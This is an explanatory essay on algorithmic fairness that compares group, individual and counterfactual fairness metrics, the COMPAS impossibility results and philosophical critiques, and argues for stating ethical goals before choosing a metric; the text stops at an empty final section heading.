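# Stating ethical goals before choosing a fairness metric: can formal metrics connect technical and ethical debate?

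## What fairness metrics measure, and the proposal to put ethical goals first

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how organisations can use predictive models without treating people unjustly. The field is based in computer science, with contributions from law and philosophy. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, employers use them to choose whom to interview, and judges in parts of the United States consult them before deciding whether to release a defendant. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have defined many fairness metrics, which are formulas that score how fair a decision procedure is, usually by comparing groups. Most of the formulas express a familiar idea, such as treating like cases alike. However, they often conflict, and a bank cannot determine from the formulas alone which idea it ought to care about.

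In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) argue that the decision-maker, the person or body that sets the rule for using a model's output, should first state its goals in ethical terms. It should then choose or build a fairness metric, and finally model how the resulting rule will affect people over time. Schwöbel and Remmers also argue that this modelling can improve ethical reasoning.

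### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers, including features such as income and credit history and whether each person repaid. A learning algorithm finds patterns that link the features to repayment, then gives each new loan applicant a score that estimates the probability that they will repay. The bank sets a threshold c and approves applicants whose score s is at least c. This notation comes from *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of definitions and the assumptions behind them. A loan officer may weigh the score against other things, but most of the literature reduces the choice to yes or no. The right value of c depends on how bad the bank thinks a default is compared with turning away a good customer, so the data alone do not determine it.

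Comparing each decision with what the applicant would have done gives four possible results, which form the cells of a confusion matrix. The numbers here are invented and describe two groups of 100 applicants each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 12 | 8 |
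| Would default, refused (true negative) | 28 | 52 |

In group 1, 60 people would repay, and in group 2, 40 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues note that this gap can cause errors in models trained only on approved borrowers and in any fairness check that relies on the missing cells.

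### Metrics that compare groups

Write A for the protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts discrimination), Y for the true outcome, with 1 for repayment, and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 for approval. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the bank to approve each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The bank in the table approves 60 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, so it fails demographic parity, which expresses the everyday principle of equal representation. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this metric. A bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. The metric also rules out even a flawless predictor when base rates differ,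 since a bank with perfect foresight would still approve 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2. Mitchell and colleagues list several reasons to want parity anyway, including that the recorded outcome may be measured less accurately for one group, or that the link between group and outcome may be unjust even if it is measured accurately.

Hardt and colleagues offered an alternative that looks only at people who qualify. Equal opportunity, as a metric, requires that those who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

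P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

The bank satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups (48 of 60 in group 1 and 32 of 40 in group 2). The principle behind this metric is that qualified people should be equally likely to get a loan or a job, whatever group they belong to. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal treatment of people who would not repay, which means the groups must have the same false positive rate. A group's false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of its members without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. The bank doesn't satisfy equalised odds, since this rate is 30% for group 1 (12 of 40) and about 13% for group 2 (8 of 60).

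The false discovery rate counts the same wrongly approved people but divides by everyone approved. This gives the share of those predicted to have the outcome who do not have it, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1). In group 1, 12 of the 60 people approved default, and in group 2, 8 of the 40 do, so the rate is 20% in both. Dividing by the whole group instead gives the false positive share, 12% against 8%, which some designers prefer because it counts everyone. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the choice of denominator tends to depend on whose point of view is taken. People subject to the decision know what they did or would have done and ask how someone like them fares, while the lender knows only its prediction and asks how far it can rely on it.

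So the same decisions pass two of these tests and fail the other two, and no rule that grants any loans could pass all four while the base rates differ. An error also means different things in different settings. In lending, a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults, while in fraud detection it is an innocent person under suspicion. The formula is the same in both cases, but the injustice seems different.

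### Individuals, blindness and counterfactuals

Group metrics compare rates and leave open how the bank treats any one applicant. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a screening model because it favours men. A man who then misses out on an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. His complaint appeals to individual fairness, the old principle, usually credited to Aristotle, that like cases deserve like treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into an inequality:

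D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of x's chances of each possible outcome under the procedure, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. With the simplest choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, two applicants 0.1 apart may differ in their chance of approval by at most ten percentage points. A bank could comply by giving everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that minimizes the decision-maker's loss while staying within the limit.

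Nearly all the ethical judgement lies in choosing d. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether two people with equal exam marks are alike when one sat the exam in a second language. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be public and open to discussion, perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They conceded that justifying the availability of such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their approach.

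A much simpler idea is to keep the protected attribute away from the model. Fairness through unawareness demands only that the prediction F not use A once it has the other features X:

F(X, A) = F(X)

Blindness is the principle that sex or race should not matter, so the model should not see it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes this rule compulsory in American credit scoring. The rule does not guarantee fairness, because other features act as proxies for the attribute that the bank removed. A postcode can reveal ethnicity in a segregated city, and a first name usually reveals sex. Dwork and colleagues connect the problem to redlining, which means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, and can be done without asking anyone's race.

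A simulation in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of the Stanford MS&E 125 course book, shows that a model without the protected attribute can still separate the groups and even exaggerate the difference between them. In the simulated population, the two groups' true outcome rates differ by 0.105. A model given the protected attribute, each person's underlying ability to repay and a proxy resembling a postcode reproduces that gap exactly. A model given only the proxy predicts a gap of 0.147. The second model also lacks the information about ability, so the wider gap cannot be attributed solely to leaving out the protected attribute.

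Recent work on credit data supports this. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that after gender was removed, age and marital status acted as proxies for it, and a model could reconstruct gender from the remaining features. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of unsecured American consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, much of the disparity returned through the interest rate, which already reflects an earlier human judgement about the borrower. That study compared income groups because its data did not include race or sex, so it is better evidence for this mechanism than for any claim about those attributes.

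Deleting every correlated feature is no remedy either. Schwöbel and Remmers give the case of a job that requires an engineering degree. In many countries men are likelier to hold one, yet an employer who asks for the degree may have a perfectly good reason. What seems to matter is whether the protected attribute causes the decision, and by what route. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a metric on that thought. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

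P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting the attribute to a value within a causal model, a diagram with equations that describe what influences what. Both sides of the formula condition on the same actual person, with features x and group a. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To test a price, the analyst infers from the evidence how aggressive the driver is likely to be, changes the driver's ethnicity in the model, works out how that affects the colour of the car, and computes the price again. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and charges by colour fails the test, because changing the driver's ethnicity changes the price. In a simple linear version of the case, the insurer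 can fix this by including ethnicity in the calculation, which lets it separate the aggressive drivers of red cars from the rest, but unawareness forbids using ethnicity.

The summary table in Schwöbel and Remmers contains a looser formula, p(F | do(A = 0)) = p(F | do(A = 1)), which compares whole populations under the two settings. The averages can match even when individuals gain or lose by the switch, so the formula does not give the personal guarantee that Kusner and colleagues had in mind. Both versions need a causal model that somebody must defend, and Schwöbel and Remmers doubt that anyone can usually supply the full one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the definition also has no meaning until an analyst chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider. A woman who had been born a man might have had a different education and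 career, and statistics alone cannot determine which of those differences the comparison should keep.

### Two debates, and a proposal for ordering them

The questions raised so far belong to two debates. The technical debate is about the formal properties of metrics. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. Anyone can check this claim, and the answer does not depend on their idea of justice. The ethical debate is about what people are owed and which inequalities are wrong. It includes claims such as "A bank should not turn a woman away because discrimination has kept her wages low," which cannot be proved or refuted mathematically.

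Schwöbel and Remmers argue that research on fair machine learning tends to mistake ethical disagreements for mathematical ones. Their main example is the apparent clash between group and individual fairness. Researchers have treated the contradiction between the formulas as a technical problem to be solved or managed through trade-offs, when both formulas validly express ethical principles. Binns had argued that the clash comes from unstated assumptions. If the employer in his example believes that women's applications look weaker because of obstacles men did not face, it can correct for that in a group metric or in the measure of similarity between candidates. If it believes the difference reflects free choices, it has little reason to correct for it. The employer has to decide first which explanation it believes, and after that the choice between group and individual metrics matters much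 less.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the social sciences, where researchers routinely distinguish a concept from the instrument that measures it. Two people may agree on what fairness is but disagree about how to measure it. If they disagree about what fairness is, Jacobs and Wallach say, they are debating values. Conducting that debate in mathematics makes it harder to follow for the people the system affects most.

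The complaint does not apply to everyone in the field. Dwork and colleagues asked for public argument over their similarity measure, and Mitchell and colleagues state that any definition of fairness encodes social goals. But it is easy to find passages where the complaint does apply. When Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for excluding the perfect predictor, they add that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". That remark is a contestable ethical judgement, although the exclusion itself can be proved. Schwöbel and Remmers, drawing on work by Benjamin Eidelson, describe a bank that lends only to the wealthy. Its predictions may be highly accurate, since wealthy people can repay even when an investment fails, but it still denies people from poorer families the loan that might have improved their position.

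Schwöbel and Remmers derive two demands from this. Decision-makers should state their ethical goals explicitly and independently of any formula, and they should judge an intervention by its effect on those goals, in particular by whether it improves the conditions that produced the unequal distribution. They make the second demand because they are dissatisfied with the standard metrics, which they call static. Lending decisions can satisfy demographic parity when they are made and still leave a group worse off later, if borrowers take on loans they cannot repay and their credit records worsen.

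Schwöbel and Remmers call the resulting three-step procedure dynamical fairness modelling. The decision-maker first sets a goal that is more concrete than a principle such as equality and that refers to the history of the place and the people concerned. For example, a bank might aim to help families build lasting credit after earlier lenders shut them out. The second step, formalisation, turns the goal into something computable. An existing metric may be enough, though they expect that many goals will need a formula that accounts for later outcomes. The third step is a model of downstream effects, which estimates how a lending rule would affect those families in later years. Citizens and ethicists can dispute the goal, specialists in measurement can ask whether the formula captures it, and social scientists can test whether the rule has the predicted effect.

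Schwöbel and Remmers concede that the model of effects, the core of the framework, is difficult to build. They also expect the approach to suit governments and public institutions better than companies, which tend to plan for the shorter term and do not usually aim to change society.

They also make the more ambitious claim that trying to model an ethical goal formally can show the people who hold it that they wanted something else. They base this on a worked example about women on company boards, after which they write that the formalised debate "has, in a way, informed the ethical one". If they are right, ethical goals still come first, but the formal work may change them.

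## What mathematics can and cannot settle about fairness

Mathematicians can prove which fairness metrics a single rule can satisfy at once, even before anyone has stated a goal. The best-known proofs came out of a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) notes that the questionnaire behind the score covers prior arrests, housing, employment and criminal behaviour among friends and family, but not race.

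Journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that each score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

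Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data on 6,150 black and white defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica had counted every score above 4 as high risk. Some critics thought that cut-off was too low and proposed 7, but the gap in error rates persisted at that cut-off.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Northpointe's criterion was equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. ProPublica's criterion was equal error rates. Chouldechova showed that a single equation, which can be derived in a few lines, relates PPV and the error rates to the base rate.

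Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN people who will reoffend. If the tool's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of them that it flags, it flags TPR × pN people correctly. It also flags FPR × (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

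and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from arithmetic, and it holds for any tool that flags at least one person correctly. Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 100 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the tool flags 40 of the 50 people who would reoffend. Since four in five flags are correct, it must wrongly flag 10 of the 50 who would not, a false positive rate of 20%. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, it flags 16 of the 20 people who would reoffend and 4 of the 80 who would not, a false positive rate of 5%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard, but someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second.

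In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and TPR were equal across the two groups, the equation implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

So when base rates differ, a tool can have the same PPV, false positive rate and true positive rate in both groups only if its PPV is 1, meaning that everyone it flags has the outcome. Both false positive rates are then zero, whatever the base rates. Such a tool may still miss many people who have the outcome, so this exception is slightly wider than perfect prediction, as writers often describe it.

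In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result about three conditions for scores that serve as probabilities. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't have it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

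A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If prediction is perfect, x is 1 and y is 0, and the equation holds for every p. Otherwise it holds for exactly one value of p, and both groups must have that base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Neither version depends on how the scores arise, so both apply to a human judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

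Small changes in the conditions can change whether fairness criteria are compatible. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score can be calibrated in each group and still produce equal true and false positive rates at a cut-off, although calibration and equal error rates are often thought to exclude each other. The invented numbers below give an example with unequal base rates.

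| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Higher score | 0.8 (50 people, 40 with the outcome) | 0.5 (32 people, 16 with the outcome) |
| Lower score | 0.2 (50 people, 10 with the outcome) | about 0.06 (68 people, 4 with the outcome) |
| True positive rate at a cut-off of 0.4 | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate at a cut-off of 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| PPV at a cut-off of 0.4 | 80% | 50% |

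Every score here is accurate for the people who receive it, and the error rates match across groups, but half the flags in group 2 are wrong. A court could therefore have kept calibration and equalized error rates, as ProPublica wanted, but only by giving up Northpointe's criterion.

Philosophers have since examined whether weaker conditions than calibration avoid the conflict. One such condition, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, showed that this condition is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalised odds. By the algebra above, if x and y are the same in both groups, the average scores differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (x − y), so x − y must be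 1, which again means perfect prediction. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a different weakening of calibration, which they call Spanning, and showed that it is consistent with equalised odds outside trivial cases. This consistency does not establish whether Spanning keeps what people valued in calibration.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems rule out a perfect result on all the metrics, but they do not show that any gain on one metric must worsen another. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, if better information raises PPV and TPR from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%. The gap between those rates halves, PPV stays equal across the groups, and no metric gets worse. Most real tools fall well short of the best combination available.

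The theorems also don't show that any one metric is better than another. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they are not recommending how to handle the conflicts, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Chouldechova also notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. Despite that long history of use, a court might have good reason to care more about the people it detains by mistake than about calibration.

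The proofs also take the outcome as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police and courts in the United States often arrest and convict black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a gap between recorded base rates may partly reflect policing. If the true rates were equal, the theorems would not rule out meeting all the conditions for true offending, although nobody could check this from arrest records.

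Measuring the rates is also a problem, because the theorems concern true rates and an auditor has only a sample. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that standard audits of small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, frequently report violations that are essentially noise. The same audits can miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and return no verdict when it is too small.

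### How the choice of similarity measure changes the conflict

Changing the measure of similarity can remove the conflict between group fairness and individual fairness, even though the conflict resembles an impossibility result. Binns, who blames the conflict on unstated assumptions, gives an example from university admissions. Applicants from group A have lower average scores than applicants from group B on the SAT, an American admissions test. The college concludes that the adversity group A faces lowers its members' scores by 100 points on average. It therefore counts an applicant from A with 1500 as similar to an applicant from B with 1600.

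The effect is clearest in the inequality of Dwork and colleagues, which limits the difference between two applicants' chances of admission to the distance d between them. Let d be the difference in their scores divided by 1,000, and suppose that group A's scores are 100 points lower at every level. With raw scores, two applicants from different groups who both scored 1500 have a distance of 0, so the college must give them the same chance. Any rule that favours high scores will then admit group A at a lower rate, and such a college can reach demographic parity only by breaking the inequality. With adjusted scores, the same two applicants are 0.1 apart, so their chances may differ by up to ten percentage points. The two groups also have identical distributions of adjusted scores. If an applicant's chance of admission rises gradually enough with the adjusted score, the college satisfies the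 inequality and admits both groups at the same rate.

A rejected applicant from group B can still complain that somebody with a lower raw score got in. Binns's answer is that this applicant disagrees with the college about what the scores represent, so switching from a group metric to an individual one would not resolve the complaint. He pairs the metrics with the assumptions that would justify them:

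| What the college believes about the gap | Individual metric | Group metric |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects personal choices | Similarity in raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It reflects unjust structures | Similarity in scores adjusted by group | Demographic parity |

The individual and group metrics in each row are compatible, and conflict arises when someone combines metrics from different rows. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) formally supports part of this claim by showing that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to base rate tracking, a group metric.

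This result depends on attributing the whole gap to injustice. If the college thinks adversity explains only 50 of the 100 points, the adjusted distributions still differ, and demographic parity is again impossible for any rule that follows the adjusted scores. Binns could reply that a college with this belief has no reason to want full parity. That seems right, but the mathematical incompatibility remains for a fixed measure of similarity.

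His reading of COMPAS is less convincing. He associates equal false positive rates with assuming structural bias, and equal calibration with assuming that the disparities are benign. But a judge could want equal false positive rates because innocent people in one group should not be wrongly detained more often than innocent people in another, whatever explains the base rates. Beliefs about causes narrow the choice of metric, but the judge also needs a view about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

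### The case against parity metrics

Hedden, a philosopher, thinks that many of these dilemmas are illusory because most of the conflicting metrics are not requirements of fairness. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and then checks which metrics it violates. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other rule could predict better.

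In Hedden's example, room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
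| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

Hedden tests the predictor against eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and it satisfies only calibration within groups. Since the base rates are equal, the impossibility theorems cannot explain these failures. The violations occur because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B have nearly even odds. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, though he allows that a violation may be evidence that something is wrong.

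Corbett-Davies and Goel had described the same phenomenon in real decisions, which they call infra-marginality, and they argue that correcting for it can do harm. To illustrate this with Hedden's rooms, suppose that each room is twice the size, that heads stands for committing a violent crime if released, and that a judge detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. To lower room B's false positive rate to 30%, the judge must release five people with a risk of 60%, of whom about three will commit a violent crime. Alternatively, the judge could raise room A's rate to 40% by detaining two or three people with a risk of 12.5%. Matching the rates therefore either puts potential victims in more danger or treats the additional detainees worse.

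Their objection also applies to blindness, the practice of leaving protected traits such as sex out of a score. In the American criminal justice system, a woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with a comparable record, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher treatment. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women.

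Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They put little trust in calibration as a safeguard, although such scores will usually be calibrated. Suppose that 20% of borrowers in a district default, whatever their ethnicity, and that a minority applicant who lives there has a high income and a true risk of 5%. A bank that looks only at the district gives this applicant a score of 20% and refuses the loan. The bank has practised redlining, even though its scores are calibrated for every ethnic group.

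### Replies, and the premises behind the examples

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, and someone could in principle establish it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk, and a tool like COMPAS instead estimates it from the behaviour of other people with similar features. They compare two car insurers, one that sets a driver's premium from the driver's own record and another that uses the accidents of people of the same age and sex. They argue that the second insurer acts wrongly unless a stronger reason justifies it, because it fails to treat the driver as an individual. If such a practice needs justification, part of the justification might be that its mistakes harm different groups proportionately, and equalised odds might be the way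 to secure that.

The argument establishes a possibility, but Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which metric makes the harm proportionate. Their premise is also controversial. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose view they discuss, holds that judging people on their own records also relies on generalisation. Their reply has less force against a second version of Hedden's case, in which the predictor can estimate any behaviour from any features, as long as it is calibrated, and people are still assigned to rooms by chance. Those estimates could come from other people's data, but it is hard to see how they would be unfair to anyone because of that person's room.

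Other replies question calibration, the surviving criterion. Writers often defend it by claiming that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, and Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, ties equal predictive accuracy to this idea. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot give scores this shared meaning, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and has a score of 8 out of 10. Among white people with that score, 80% have the outcome, and the same is true of 20-year-olds. The figure is 67.5% among women with that score and 70% among white women of 20 with that score. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but this does not tell a judge which figure applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration within every possible group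 would solve it, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that, because an analyst could always define a group made up of the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen compares algorithms with ordinary hiring. People do not think that a lack of calibration in hiring entails unfair bias, and he finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different. Together with Hu's argument, this suggests that calibration is more like one useful check among several than the one statistical requirement of fairness. Hu accepts that someone may yet find a better defence of calibration as a requirement.

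These disputes are only partly formal. Anyone can verify the figures in Hedden's table, but his conclusion also depends on the judgement that the predictor is perfectly fair. Readers accept this because people received their coins by chance and nobody has suffered oppression for being in room A. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender are different in these respects. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, and he is right that this refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But his example does not settle whether fairness requires them in a Florida court, given how the defendants there came to have their records.

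Such judgements can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same numbers, as a disagreement between Hu and Eva shows. In a 2022 paper, Eva described a car insurer that scores drivers by their credit rating. Among old drivers, those with bad credit have twice as many accidents as those with good credit, while among young drivers credit makes no difference. The insurer overstates the risk of old drivers relative to young ones when their credit is good, and understates it when their credit is bad. Eva considers the scheme fair to both age groups because the errors cancel out. Hu considers it unfair to the young because the insurer sorts them by a feature that has no bearing on how they drive.

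The single threshold of Corbett-Davies and Goel also has ethical premises. Let r be a defendant's risk, C the harm of the crime and D the harm of detention. If the judge wants to minimise total harm, detention makes sense when r × C is greater than D, which means when r is greater than D/C. One threshold suits everyone only if this ratio is the same for everyone, and the ratio may be higher for a single parent whose children would go into care. Someone could also reject the goal of minimising total harm, for example because they care more about how the harm is distributed. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that their approach has exceptions. A bank could hold some groups of borrowers to a different standard to distribute wealth better in the long run, and a university might do the same for admissions because a diverse student body benefits all its students. Accurate risk estimates are still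 useful in such cases, but the bank or university must decide what it wants to achieve before it can set its thresholds.

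## Stating an ethical goal before choosing a metric

A bank that promises to treat women and men equally might mean that it will apply the same rules to both, or that it wants both to end up equally able to borrow, which could require different rules for a time. The promise fits nearly every metric described so far, so it does not help the bank choose one. Schwöbel and Remmers ask decision-makers to state a more specific aim, which they call an ethical goal.

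### What the statement has to contain

An adequate statement identifies who is at a disadvantage and why, what should improve for them, over what period, and which inequalities the decision-maker will accept. Schwöbel and Remmers emphasize the causes of disadvantage. For example, what diversity should mean in a workplace depends on which groups were missing and why. They say less about accepted inequalities, but these are hard to leave out, because the impossibility results show that some rates will usually differ between groups. If the decision-maker does not specify which differences are tolerable, whoever writes the software will end up deciding.

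Their main example is quotas for women on European company boards. A 2013 report for the European Commission gave three aims for such measures: to improve women's ability to compete for posts, to limit the damage that unequal family responsibilities do to women's position at work, and to balance the sexes in powerful bodies. The table below sets out the three levels for this case. The wording of the goal is invented.

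| Level | Company boards |
|---|---|
| Abstract principle | Women and men should be equal at work. |
| Ethical goal | Few women reach company boards, partly because they do more of the work at home and miss the posts that lead there. Within fifteen years, women should be as likely as men to gain the experience that boards look for. Boards may go on preferring experienced candidates, and the balance may vary from one company to another. |
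| Metric | Demographic parity: the appointment rate is the same for women and men. |

A government could satisfy the metric quickly by ordering companies to appoint women, and still not address why few women have the experience. It could also make real progress towards the goal for ten years while the metric barely moved. Someone who has only the principle and the formula would not see either possibility.

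The phrase "equality of opportunity" appears at all three levels and means something different at each. As an ethical goal, it has a formal version, which requires employers to apply the same criteria to everyone, and a substantive version, which requires people to have equal chances of meeting those criteria. Schwöbel and Remmers match the metric called equal opportunity to the formal version. An employer who wants the substantive version but picks the metric by its name will therefore end up with one that matches the formal version.

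### Two worldviews in college admissions

The explanation of the disadvantage is often the most disputed part of the statement, because it rests on beliefs that the available data cannot fully check. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes these beliefs. It distinguishes the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, which holds the measurements the decision-maker has. For example, a college cares about an applicant's potential but sees test scores and essays. It wants to predict how well the applicant will do, but the outcome it records may be a first-year grade average.

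The college can act only on what it observes, so it has to make an assumption about how the two spaces are related. Under the worldview called "what you see is what you get", measurement keeps applicants in the right positions relative to one another. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, so a gap between their scores shows that the measurements are distorted.

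In an invented example, 600 applicants from well-funded schools and 400 from poorly funded schools compete for 200 places, and SAT scores are 130 points lower in the second group at every percentile. A college that takes the scores at face value sets one cut-off at 1400 and admits 170 applicants from the first group and 30 from the second. A college that believes the groups are equal admits the top fifth of each, which means 120 applicants from the first group with a cut-off of 1440 and 80 from the second with a cut-off of 1310. An applicant from a well-funded school who scored 1420 would get into the first college but not the second, which would admit an applicant from a poorly funded school who scored 1320.

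Each procedure is wrong by the standards of the other worldview. Friedler and colleagues show that if the scores are structurally biased, a mechanism that treats people with similar scores similarly will discriminate between the groups. If the scores are accurate, a mechanism that equalises the groups' results is unfair to individuals. They conclude that no mechanism suits both worldviews. Binns's admissions example showed that individual metrics are less closely tied to one worldview, and group metrics to the other, than this suggests, but the two colleges still disagree whichever type of metric they use.

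Collecting more data will not always settle whether a prediction discriminates. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use a simpler version of the framework, in which the groups are identical in the construct space rather than nearly identical. They stress that the construct is typically unmeasurable. For example, no one can learn the true rates of reoffending from arrest records, so anyone who wants to say whether a prediction discriminates must assume something about those rates.

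Both worldviews also combine factual claims with moral ones, and a statement of goals should separate them. The claim that SAT scores reflect readiness for college equally well in the two groups is factual, though hard to check, while the claim that colleges should give out places based on readiness is moral. "We're all equal" is especially easy to misread, because it has two interpretations that lead to the same cut-offs. A college may believe that the groups are equally ready, or it may accept that they are not and decide to treat them as if they were, because applicants did not choose their schools. Evidence that students from poorly funded schools struggle with the coursework would count against the first position but not the second, although a college that holds the second might then owe those students extra teaching.

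Even a complete explanation of the gap does not determine which metric to use. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) give two counterexamples to the natural moral rule to draw from the worldviews, which requires equal selection rates exactly when the groups' differences stem from injustice or faulty measurement. The lending case described earlier also counts against this rule, because equal approval rates can harm women even if their lower wages are entirely unjust. So the statement has to cover both what went wrong and what should improve.

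### The testing debate of 1966 to 1976

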